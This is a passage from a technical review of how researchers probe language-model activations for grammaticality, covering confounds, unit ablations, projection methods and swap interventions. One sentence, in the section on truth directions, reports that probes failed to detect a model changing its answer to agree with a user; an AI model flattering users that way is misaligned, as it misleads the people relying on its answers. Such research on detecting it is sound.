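BLiMP pairs "There proves to be a popsicle scaring Frank" with "\*There continued to be a popsicle scaring Frank". The label on the second sentence is doubtful, since "There continued to be delays" is ordinary English. Zhou and colleagues use this pair and "Even Sonia had often/\*ever hidden" as an example of low similarity, which would be unsurprising if the popsicle pair contains no error.

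Faulty pairs scattered at random shrink the phenomenon's contribution to the mean difference vector without changing that contribution's direction. It shrinks by a tenth if a tenth of the pairs contain no error, and by a fifth if a tenth have their labels reversed. Faults that cluster around one word do more harm. If every pair with "continued" is faulty, for example, those pairs all add the same word difference to the mean without adding any response to an error.

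Human checks of a small sample can easily miss such clusters, and BLiMP's checks covered only five pairs per paradigm. Researchers can look for the clusters by averaging the difference vectors separately for each edited word, then examining any word whose average points in an unusual direction.

### Surprisal

An ungrammatical sentence is usually less probable than its partner, so a vector that separates the two could reflect probability instead of grammaticality. The activation at each token helps the model predict the next token, and an unexpected word can change those predictions whether or not it breaks a rule.

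Li and Kim designed an experiment to separate grammaticality from probability. They used mass-mean probes on 25 models, from Pythia-14m (14 million parameters) to Qwen3-14B (14 billion). A probe with direction θ classifies a sentence with activation x as grammatical when θ · x is above zero. They usually repeated each test 100 times with different random samples of sentences.

As a baseline, they shuffled the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" among the sentences and computed θ again. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled probes and beat them by at least five percentage points on average. In the pre-critical region, just before the error, probes scored between 2.62 points below the baseline and 1.65 points above it, so a five-point margin is cautious.

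A shuffled-label baseline measures how well a probe can do by chance, but it does not rule out a confound, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the sentences at once. If "gone" appears only in ungrammatical sentences, a probe that detects "gone" will easily beat the baseline.

To test whether θ encoded probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth, then tested each probe on a dataset they had left out. If θ mainly encoded probability, this sampling would have reversed its direction, and the probe would have done worse than chance on ordinary sentences, where the grammatical ones tend to be more probable.

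Accuracy barely fell. The largest loss in any model was 3.19 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling, and one model gained 6.12 points. The opposite sampling, which should have helped a probability detector, changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Five of the best models averaged only 66.6% accuracy in English, so a loss of three points would be about a fifth of their margin over chance, but this is still far from the reversal that a probability detector would show.

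A vector that responded to sudden jumps in surprisal at a single word could still pass Li and Kim's test. A sentence's total probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. Suppose a grammatical sentence has ten words with a surprisal of 7 each, for a total of 70, and an ungrammatical sentence has four words with a surprisal of 4 and one with a surprisal of 15, for a total of 31. The ungrammatical sentence is much more probable overall, but its most surprising word is more than twice as surprising as any word in the grammatical one.

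A closer control would compare the error with a grammatical word that is equally unexpected. A rare name such as "Cordelia" might be as improbable as "herself" after "Many girls insulted". To isolate what surprise contributes at the full stop, one could subtract the activation for "Many girls insulted Cordelia" from the activation for the same sentence with a common name.

Li and Kim's sampling also breaks up the minimal pairs, so it cannot test individual difference vectors. To keep the pairs intact, a researcher could select those in which the model assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence. GPT-2 does this for 18.5% of BLiMP, or about 12,400 pairs. If the mean difference vector for these pairs points the same way as the mean for the other pairs, total probability cannot explain the direction. The researcher would need to check the labels first, because faulty pairs are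 probably more common in this subset.

### Meaning and plausibility

An edit can also make a sentence strange, and datasets differ in whether they label this a grammatical error. In some BLiMP paradigms, the "ungrammatical" sentence has an unsuitable subject or object, as in "The eyebrow visited Irene". SCaMP, a set of generated English sentences by McCoy and Griffiths, treats such sentences as implausible and labels their grammaticality separately. A vector from those BLiMP paradigms would be a plausibility vector by SCaMP's definition.

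Li and Kim tested whether grammaticality vectors respond to other properties that make sentences more or less acceptable. They used 26 datasets in which the contrast was not grammatical:

- six compared events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable
- nine divided sentences by human ratings, such as how easy they were to picture
- eleven compared true and false statements

They fitted probes to BLiMP paradigms and tested them on these datasets, then did the reverse. About 11% of the probes succeeded in each direction, compared with 56% when both datasets were grammatical. The successes were concentrated in a few of the non-grammatical datasets.

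The success criterion is cautious, so the 11% is unlikely to be noise, and grammaticality vectors and plausibility vectors seem to overlap. The gap between 11% and 56% probably overstates how distinct the two kinds of vector are, because the BLiMP paradigms share a vocabulary and a style that the other datasets lack. But a change of source cannot explain the whole gap, because when Li and Kim fitted probes to sentences from linguistics publications, the probes still succeeded on at least 27 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in every model except the smallest.

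SCaMP allows a second test, because each of its datasets comes in a plausible and an implausible version. Every implausible sentence has something wrong with its meaning, and half also have a grammatical error. A detector that only distinguished normal sentences from odd ones would fail on these, since all of them are odd. Li and Kim fitted probes to the plausible versions and tested them on both. Accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower on average on the implausible versions, and 90.2% of the probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset also succeeded on its implausible counterpart.

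A detector that measures how odd a sentence is might still pass. Suppose a grammatical error and an implausible meaning each add 1 to a sentence's oddness. In the plausible version, the grammatical sentences score 0 and the ungrammatical ones 1. In the implausible version, they score 1 and 2. With a fixed cut-off at 0.5, the detector would classify every implausible sentence as ungrammatical and be right half the time. But Li and Kim subtract an average activation from each sentence's activation before classifying it. If they computed that average separately for each dataset, the point added by implausibility would cancel, and the detector would do as well on the implausible version as on the plausible one. Comparing the scores of plausible and implausible grammatical sentences would show whether the detector also responds to implausibility.

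### Projecting one direction out of another

A more direct approach is to remove the plausibility part of the grammaticality vector and see what remains. Let θ be the grammaticality vector and φ the difference vector for another property, such as plausible minus implausible. Subtracting from θ its projection along φ gives a new vector:

θ' = θ − (θ · φ / |φ|²) φ

For example, if θ = (3, 4) and φ = (2, 0), then θ · φ is 6 and |φ|² is 4. We subtract (6/4)φ = (3, 0) from θ, which leaves θ' = (0, 4). θ' is always at right angles to φ, because θ' · φ = θ · φ − θ · φ = 0.

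Li and Kim applied this to probes for BLiMP and SCaMP. Removing the average of the vectors from all 26 non-grammatical datasets had little effect on accuracy, and neither did removing only the vector most similar to θ. As a control, they removed the average of 26 vectors from other grammatical datasets, and the probes could no longer detect grammaticality. The smallest models were the most sensitive to these removals. Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect mostly grammaticality, along with some general acceptability.

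The formula guarantees that the plausible and implausible sentences have exactly the same average score on θ', because φ is the average activation of the plausible sentences minus that of the implausible ones, and θ' · φ = 0. If θ' still detects grammaticality, then θ did not depend on the difference in average score between the two groups.

This guarantee covers only the sentences used to compute φ. Another set of plausible and implausible sentences could have a different difference vector, and θ' could still respond to it. If φ is averaged over many datasets, θ' could score plausible sentences too high in one dataset and too low in another, as long as the errors cancel.

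Removing φ from θ leaves a vector θ' of length |θ|√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity of θ and φ, so if c is 0.2, θ' keeps 98% of the length of θ. A poor estimate of φ would usually have a low cosine similarity with θ, so the probe would survive its removal, and this would prove very little. The control with grammatical vectors shows that the method can destroy a probe when φ contains the right signal, but it cannot show whether the other 26 datasets measured plausibility well. Removing all 26 directions, rather than only their average or the closest one, would be a stricter test.

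A large drop in accuracy would also have been ambiguous, because the sentences used to compute φ might have differed in grammaticality too. In that case, the removal would have removed part of the signal it was meant to isolate.

The same formula works for length or word endings if the researcher can compute a suitable φ. But projection removes everything along φ, including any part of the phenomenon that points that way. In the earlier agreement example, projecting the verb-ending vector v out of 2v + 2g leaves 2g only if v and g are at right angles. Averaging balanced singular and plural pairs removes v without this loss.

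### Dominant dimensions

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions with large values, which they called rogue dimensions, can dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and three other models of the time. In two layers of XLNet, one of these models, a single dimension out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Yet setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions.

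Subtraction solves part of this problem. One dimension in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero, and it would cancel if it had the same value in both sentences of a pair. But a dimension can also vary a lot from sentence to sentence, and this variation remains in the difference vector. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the average activation was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because a few dimensions still had far more variance than the rest.

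Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in the difference vectors of recent models. They computed a mean difference vector for negation in each of English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese, then measured the average cosine similarity between the languages' vectors before and after setting the largest dimension to zero.

| Model | Share of squared length in the largest dimension | Cosine similarity before | Cosine similarity after |
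|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Simple arithmetic explains the inflated values. Suppose one dimension accounts for a share ρ of the squared length of both vectors and has the same sign in each, and the remaining entries have a cosine similarity of c. Then:

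cosine similarity = ρ + (1 − ρ)c

With ρ = 0.9 and c = 0.64, this gives a cosine similarity of 0.964, close to the values for the two larger Gemma models. Even if the remaining entries were unrelated, the similarity would be 0.9. In the smallest Gemma model, the dimension was large in some languages and negligible in others, which made the vectors look less alike than they were.

The dimension seems unrelated to negation. When Nguyen and colleagues used the vectors to add or remove negation in the models' translations, setting that dimension to zero changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

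Researchers have to check each model separately for very large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no larger than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. An average over many models, like the one Zhou and colleagues calculated over 104, could therefore mix cosine similarities that reflect thousands of dimensions with others that reflect only a few.

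Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the corrected similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values also helped, as did removing the directions along which activations vary most. For difference vectors, the researcher should find those directions in ordinary text, because the strongest direction in the difference vectors themselves might be the phenomenon.

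### Confounds and controls

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Edited word | Vectors are similar only when pairs swap the same words | Hold out the swapped words, balance the swaps or read at a later shared token |
| Vocabulary and templates | The vector fails on new verbs or sentence structures | Use more words and test on a different dataset |
| Length, tokenisation and word order | The mean resembles a length vector, or the tokens compared are different parts of speech | Match the number of tokens and subtract at a shared token |
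| Faulty pairs | The average for one edited word points in an unusual direction | Check the labels and remove doubtful pairs |
| Surprisal | The vector reverses when the ungrammatical sentence is more probable | Select such pairs, or compare errors with equally unexpected grammatical words |
| Plausibility | The vector separates plausible from implausible grammatical sentences | Test on non-grammatical contrasts and project out the plausibility vector |
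| Dominant dimensions | Cosine similarity changes sharply without one dimension | Standardise the activations or set that dimension to zero |

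## Whether the vector encodes one phenomenon or ungrammaticality in general

"\*The dog bark" contains a particular kind of error, a failure of subject-verb agreement. It is also ungrammatical, like any other sentence with an error in it. Its difference vector could therefore include the model's response to agreement errors, a response to errors of every kind, or both. We can write the mean difference vector for phenomenon k as

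dₖ = w + pₖ

where w is the part shared by all phenomena and pₖ is the part peculiar to phenomenon k.

Pairs from one phenomenon cannot separate the two parts, because every sentence that breaks the agreement rule is also ungrammatical. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes this problem more generally, explaining that recovering a separate vector for each concept requires pairs that differ in that concept alone. Comparing phenomena partly avoids the problem. A vector from agreement errors should also separate grammatical sentences from, for example, island violations if w is large, but not if w is zero and the specific parts are unrelated.

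### Transfer to other violations

Li and Kim computed a mass-mean probe from example sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP paradigms. The ungrammatical examples break many different rules, so the parts specific to each rule should largely average out and leave w. The probe generally did better in larger models, succeeding on 13.4% of the paradigms in the smallest, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

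They also used the probe to compare the two sentences in each BLiMP pair, as in the usual probability test. In small models, the probe picked the grammatical sentence less often than the model's probabilities did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In some larger models, it picked the grammatical sentence more often, by up to 6.89 points. That is a strong result for a vector computed from sentences that differ from BLiMP's in source, vocabulary and style.

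In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted a separate probe to each of the 40 paradigms with an annotated critical region and tested each probe on all 40, for 1,600 combinations per model. Probes failed in the pre-critical region, as expected, and worked in both the critical and final regions. On average, about 56% of the combinations succeeded. According to the annotations, only 212 of the 1,600 combinations (13%) stay within a phenomenon. Even if all 212 succeeded, nearly half of the combinations across different phenomena must have succeeded too.

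Probes were still more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena. The average gap was 14.0 percentage points in the critical region and 6.64 points in the final region, and it was largest in small and mid-sized models. So the vectors seem to encode both the specific phenomenon and ungrammaticality in general, with the specific part mattering less by the end of the sentence. The general response may build up by then, or the influence of the edited word may fade.

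The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because 40 of the 212 combinations within a phenomenon test a probe on new sentences from its own paradigm, with the same template and word swaps. More than half of the 212 come from two phenomena, determiner-noun agreement and NPI licensing. The gap is therefore weak evidence about smaller families such as quantifiers, which have only one annotated paradigm.

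### Transfer to other languages

Li and Kim repeated the exercise across languages with five of their best models. Within German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, successful probes averaged 61.4% accuracy, against 66.6% in English. They then fitted probes to English sentences and tested them on the other languages. Compared with probes fitted in the same language, the share of successful probes fell only slightly in the two Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim connect the Llama result with multilingual training, but Qwen3-4B is multilingual too, so multilingual training can't be the whole explanation.

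This is compatible with the tiny cosines, all below 0.05, that Zhou and colleagues found between English and Chinese pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same models. A probe averages over many sentences, so it can use a shared part that is barely visible in single pairs. A general response to errors might even explain why, surprisingly, English polarity items were as close to Chinese filler-gap dependencies as to Chinese polarity items. If w is all that the two languages share, matching the phenomena should make no difference. Li and Kim's cross-language test cannot settle this, because it pools the phenomena within each language.

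### Units that respond to errors

Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for individual units rather than directions. They ranked the units by a t-test on their absolute activations, dividing the difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical averages by the uncertainty in that difference. In Gemma-3-4B, the top 1% is 870 of 87,040 units.

Taking absolute values selects different units from those with the largest entries in a difference vector. A unit whose values stay close to 2 on grammatical sentences and −2 on ungrammatical ones has an entry of about 4 in the mean difference vector, but the t-test finds almost no difference because the absolute values are about the same.

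The units selected using one half of a paradigm overlapped heavily with those selected using the other half. The overlap fell to about chance when Kryvosheieva and colleagues used pseudo-minimal pairs, which they made by randomly labelling half of a paradigm's grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". They conclude that neither BLiMP's templates nor units with unusually extreme values can explain the heavy overlap.

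The control rules out units that would be selected regardless of the labels. But like Li and Kim's shuffled labels, it doesn't rule out units that respond to the edited word.

The same paper has a better control for word changes. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical, and selected units for these swaps. On average, 13.33% of the units selected for agreement paradigms were also selected for the swaps. The table shows this overlap alongside the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and between agreement and other rules. The English figures are averages over seven models, and the Russian and Chinese figures come from Gemma-3-4B alone.

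| Kind of agreement | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with other rules |
|---|---|---|
| English: determiner-noun | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| English: subject-verb | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| English: anaphor | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Russian: anaphor | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| Russian: noun phrase | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Russian: floating quantifier | 24.3% | 17.1% |
| Russian: subject-predicate | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Chinese: anaphor number | 2.1% | 1.2% |
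| Chinese: classifier-noun | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Chinese: anaphor gender | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models, and the English and Russian figures support this. Their conclusion that agreement units mainly capture syntax is less secure, because the English units overlap more with the units for harmless word swaps (13.3%) than with the units for other grammatical errors (5.7% to 8.2%). Some of the units that agreement paradigms share may be responding to a changed noun or verb. The comparison is not exact, since the harmless swaps mix sentences from all 67 paradigms.

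The units for Chinese classifier-noun agreement overlap less with the units for other kinds of agreement than chance would predict, so the Chinese figures don't show a common category. This is not very surprising, because a Chinese classifier depends on what sort of thing the noun refers to, whereas English agreement mostly depends on number.

The overlap expected by chance may also be higher than 1% in English. In a separate search of the updates that each layer adds, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers, while those for NPI licensing, islands and filler-gap dependencies were mostly in the initial ones. If two sets of units each made up 1% of a model and were drawn at random from the same tenth of it, they would overlap by 10% on average. A baseline of random units drawn from the same layers would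 show how much of the overlap between kinds of agreement exceeds chance.

The researchers also disabled different numbers of selected units and tried a different replacement value. The table gives the average drop in BLiMP accuracy, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
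| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Set 1% of units to the model's average activation | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Disabling the selected units always lowers accuracy more than disabling random ones, but at 5% the difference is small. Replacing units with the average activation also narrows the gap. These tests disable the units for a paradigm and measure accuracy on that same paradigm. Testing whether agreement has a common mechanism would require disabling the units for determiner-noun agreement and checking whether accuracy falls more on subject-verb agreement than on, say, NPI licensing.

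### How general and specific parts can coexist

No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 paradigms. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against units that handle syntax in general. Hardy and Padó similarly found no sparse-autoencoder component common to all the phenomena. Li and Kim's probes, however, transfer widely.

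These findings are compatible, because a direction can be general even if no single unit contributes much to it. Suppose an activation has 10,000 entries, one per unit. The general part w contributes 0.1 to every entry, and the specific part for agreement contributes 1 to each of 100 entries, so both parts have length 10. If all the entries are equally noisy, selecting the top 1% of units picks exactly the 100 with the specific part, and the general part has no effect on which units are chosen.

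Low cosines between phenomena are also compatible with transfer. Take two phenomena with these mean difference vectors:

agreement: (2, 3, 0)

islands: (2, 0, 3)

The first entry is the general part and the others are specific. The cosine similarity is only 4/13, or about 0.31. Suppose scores along the agreement vector follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, and the cut-off is halfway between the classes. The agreement vector would classify agreement sentences with about 82% accuracy and island sentences with about 61%. Both are well above chance, so a study that counts above-chance results would report wide transfer, while one that compares cosines would report that vectors are most alike within a phenomenon. The Syntactic Sensitivity Index would leave out the general part.

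Research on truth faces the same problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to several kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but failed almost entirely to detect cases where a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted to all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a general direction can exist even when transfer fails. Removing the general directions left others that worked for one kind of statement and hardly at all for the rest, so successful transfer does not rule out more specific directions.

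Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of their probes, but not with ordinary cosine similarity. They weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The measure gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely change, because those directions cannot affect a classification. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nobody seems to have tried it on grammatical difference vectors, where it might resolve much of the apparent disagreement between studies of similarity and of transfer.

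The balance between the two parts may also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to simple affirmative statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4. The same probe misclassified almost all negated statements in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well to them only in the middle layers. Li and Kim read only the last layer, so their results can't show whether grammatical errors follow a similar pattern across layers.

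### Separating the two parts

Adding the difference vectors of two classes strengthens what they share, and subtracting one from the other isolates what distinguishes them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this with affirmative and negated statements, taking the sum as the general truth direction and the difference as the part that depends on negation.

With more classes, we can average the mean difference vectors over phenomena and subtract that average from each vector. Here is an invented example with three phenomena. The first entry is again the general part, and each phenomenon also has one entry of its own.

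| Phenomenon | Mean difference vector | After subtracting the average, (2, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (2, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −1, −1) |
| NPI licensing | (2, 0, 3, 0) | (0, −1, 2, −1) |
| Island effects | (2, 0, 0, 3) | (0, −1, −1, 2) |

The last column no longer contains the general part, but the separation is imperfect. The average still contains a third of each specific part, so its cosine similarity with the true general vector, (2, 0, 0, 0), is only 0.76. With 12 phenomena instead of three, it would be 0.92. The subtraction also gives the specific vectors a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another (−0.09 with 12 phenomena), although the true specific parts are at right angles. Small negative cosines after the subtraction are therefore not evidence that the model represents the phenomena as opposites.

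Projection is better when the model responds to some errors more strongly than others. Suppose we keep (2, 1, 1, 1) as the general vector, and a stronger response doubles the agreement vector to (4, 6, 0, 0). Subtracting the general vector leaves (2, 5, −1, −1), which still contains half of the general part. The projection formula first scales the general vector to fit. The dot product is 14 and the squared length of the general vector is 7, so we subtract it twice:

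(4, 6, 0, 0) − 2 × (2, 1, 1, 1) = (0, 4, −2, −2)

Projection can still remove some of the specific part, and both methods remove more of it when phenomena overlap. Suppose the three phenomena are subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement and islands. Both kinds of agreement have the vector (2, 3, 0), and islands have (2, 0, 3). The average is (2, 2, 1). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, −1) for agreement, which removes two-thirds of the agreement component because the supposedly general average contains it. The island vector becomes (0, −2, 2), with a large negative agreement component. This could easily happen with BLiMP, where 16 of the 67 paradigms test some kind of agreement.

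One remedy is to average the two kinds of agreement first, so that agreement counts only once. In the example, this gives an overall average of (2, 1.5, 1.5) and leaves (0, 1.5, −1.5) for agreement. The 1.5 is better than before but still only half of the original 3. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) similarly centres activations on the average of the class averages, which stops a class with many examples from dominating. It then filters out the directions in which the other classes vary more than the target class.

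Ying and colleagues handled overlap by repeatedly fitting a probe, projecting its direction out of the activations and fitting another. They looked first for directions common to all their domains, then for directions shared by some of them, and finally for directions specific to one. The same procedure for grammar might start with directions for any error, then move to those for agreement of any kind, and finally to those for subject-verb agreement. Agreement would then have its own level instead of being forced into either the general or the specific component.

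Li and Kim projected out the average of 26 other grammaticality vectors, which reduced their probes to chance. If they fitted those probes to many datasets at once, as they did in their probability test, the probes were mostly general to begin with, so this result doesn't show that a vector from one phenomenon contains nothing specific to it. A more informative test would take a vector from one paradigm, project out a general vector from the other phenomena, and check whether the remainder still classifies new sentences from that paradigm and closely related ones.

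### Whether linguists' categories are the right units

All of these calculations require deciding which paradigms belong together. BLiMP's categories come from linguistic theory, and a model may group the same sentences differently. One option is to revise the categories based on the clusters found in the model.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) tried a similar approach with BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that use the words on both sides of each token. They trained a small add-on to pick the grammatical sentence from two, then estimated how much each of a model's 144 attention heads contributed to its accuracy. A head's contribution is the average change in accuracy when it is added to different subsets of the other heads. This gave 144 numbers for each paradigm, and they grouped paradigms with similar numbers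 into ten clusters.

Many of the clusters matched BLiMP's phenomena, and some of the exceptions make linguistic sense. For example, the filler-gap cluster included sentences like "It's himself that this cashier attacked", which BLiMP classes as binding but which also move a phrase to the front. Fekete and Bjerva then removed the ten most important heads for one paradigm and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six clusters found in both models, accuracy fell significantly more on paradigms inside the cluster than on those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference, so the paradigms in at least some of the clusters share mechanisms.

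A model can also split a category that linguists disagree about. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, copied activations from one sentence of a pair into the model's run on the other to find the components that changed its prediction. In Pythia-1B, the same few attention heads carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions they tested. For the eight contexts that allow "any" or "ever", such as negation, questions and conditionals, the important components varied from context to context. Some linguists have proposed a single condition for all these contexts and others have argued for several. The result is relevant to that debate, although it concerns a model rather than speakers.

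Different methods suggest different categories. Fekete and Bjerva found a cluster for NPI licensing, where Kumon and Yanaka found no common mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka's filler-gap constructions share attention heads, yet BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms share only 13.2% of their units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' data. These studies used different models and measured different things. Kumon and Yanaka traced how a model uses "who" to predict what comes next, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how a model's activations change after an error. A model could use the same heads to find the filler and still respond differently to each kind of mistake.

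The clusters can also be unstable. Fekete and Bjerva compared repeated runs of their clustering using purity, the share of paradigms that belong to the most common reference group in their cluster. For RoBERTa, new runs matched the original clusters with a purity of 0.765, compared with 0.285 for random clusters. For BERT, purity was only 0.497, slightly lower than the 0.530 that RoBERTa's clusters scored against BERT's. BERT also put 25 of the 67 paradigms, from nine different phenomena, into one cluster. Groups that change when the algorithm runs again are a poor basis for redrawing a linguistic category.

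Groupings may also depend on how long a model has trained. In Pythia-1B, the shared filler-gap mechanism was close to its final strength for embedded questions after 4,000 training steps. But after 10,000 steps, it was still below its final strength for pseudo-clefts such as "Who the dancer is listening to is …", which are much rarer in text. A researcher studying an early checkpoint might have put the two constructions in different categories.

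The case for using clusters to choose which difference vectors to average is stronger than the case for using them to revise a grammar of English. For averaging, a new grouping only has to predict transfer better than BLiMP's does, on paradigms and word swaps not used to form the clusters. Explanations of the clusters have so far mostly come after the clusters were found, and linguistic theory is rich enough that one can usually find something any two constructions share. Revising the grammar would also require evidence from speakers, because a model could process two constructions in the same way for reasons unrelated to how people process them.

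## Whether the model uses the direction: intervention tests

A vector can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without affecting the model's output. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of activations, but the model's predictions depend only on the differences its later layers respond to.

For example, suppose a two-entry activation is (3, 1) after a singular subject and (−3, 1) after a plural one. A probe could tell the two apart perfectly from the first entry. But if the later layers choose between "is" and "are" using only the second entry, the model makes the same choice after both subjects, and changing the first entry has no effect on that choice.

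The syntax probes in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* show a similar gap in real models. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the pairs the model got right.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change activations along it while the model runs. Duan et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. instead disabled individual entries of the activations.

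### Adding, removing and swapping

Let h be an activation, v the vector to test and v̂ the same vector rescaled to length 1. The simplest intervention, often called steering, adds the vector with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv̂

Removal sets every sentence to the same value along v̂. If μ is the model's average activation, then:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v̂) v̂

A swap needs two sentences, a base b and a source s. The base keeps its own activation except for the component along v̂, which comes from the source:

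h_b′ = h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · v̂) v̂

| Intervention | What a change in the output shows | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The direction is sufficient to change the output | Add a random vector of the same length |
| Removal | The component is necessary at that layer and token | Move the activation the same distance in a random direction |
| Swap | The component is sufficient, at a value the model itself produced | Move the activation the same distance in a random direction |

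Adding the vector can push an activation far outside its normal range, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to the vector's meaning. Swapping values along v̂ mostly avoids this because both values come from real sentences.

If v is the pair's own difference vector, the swap replaces the whole activation, because h_s − h_b lies entirely along v. Swapping along a mean difference vector from other pairs transfers only the part of the difference that this pair shares with them. Comparing the two swaps shows how much of the pair's effect the mean vector reproduces.

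In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the direction that best separates English from Chinese text in Qwen 3.5-2B, then added it while the model was writing English. The share of Chinese characters in the output rose to 0.994, compared with 0.027 when he added a random vector of the same length. This random control shows that the change in language was not a side effect of disturbing the model.

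A fair control for a removal or swap has to move the activation as far as the real intervention does. Putting a random direction into the formula is not enough. Random directions are nearly at right angles to any given difference, so swapping along one barely moves the activation.

### A swap worked through

Take "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senators" as the source. The next word should be "is" for the base and "are" for the source. Suppose the mean difference vector from many other pairs, singular minus plural, is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activations at "senators" have these invented values:

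| | Activation | Component along v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
| Source | (−1, −1, 3) | −1.4 |
| Base after the swap | (0.6, −2.2, 2) | −1.4 |

The component has to fall by 4, so the swap subtracts 4v̂:

(3, 1, 2) − (2.4, 3.2, 0) = (0.6, −2.2, 2)

The third entry stays at 2, although it is 3 in the source, because v̂ is zero in that entry. Rescaling to length 1 is essential because using (3, 4, 0) instead of v̂ in the formula would move the activation 25 times too far.

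Suppose, for simplicity, that the later layers set the log odds of "is" against "are" equal to the component along v̂. Before the swap, the log odds are 2.6, which makes "is" about 13.5 times as probable as "are". After the swap, they are −1.4, which makes "are" about 4 times as probable as "is", so the model now continues a singular sentence with a plural verb. The swap divides the odds of "is" against "are" by e⁴, or about 55.

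### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) was the first broad comparison of directions using swaps. It tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 29 English tasks, which cover agreement, reflexive pronouns, NPI licensing, filler-gap dependencies and sentences whose beginnings invite a wrong reading.

CausalGym uses alternation pairs to study how a change in the input changes the predicted word. Each sentence stops just before that word, so both members of a pair are grammatical and each has its own correct continuation. In a violation pair such as "The author is" and "\*The author are", the second sentence already contains the error, so no continuation is correct. CausalGym therefore tests s, the vector for the subject's number in the earlier agreement example, rather than g, the vector for agreement itself.

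The effect of a swap is the log odds-ratio:

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p′(y_s | b, s) / p′(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b is the base's correct next word ("is"), y_s is the source's ("are"), and p and p′ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. A value of zero means the swap had no effect. In the worked example, the value is 4.

Arora and colleagues found each direction from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. At each layer, they took the largest average effect at any token position, then averaged these effects across layers. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model, first over all 29 tasks and then for the task with sentences like "The author near the senators". Selectivity is a corrected score, explained below.

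| What the swap copies | Effect, all tasks | Selectivity, all tasks | Effect, author task | Selectivity, author task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search direction | 10.74 | 3.34 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Linear probe direction | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.78 | 6.26 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
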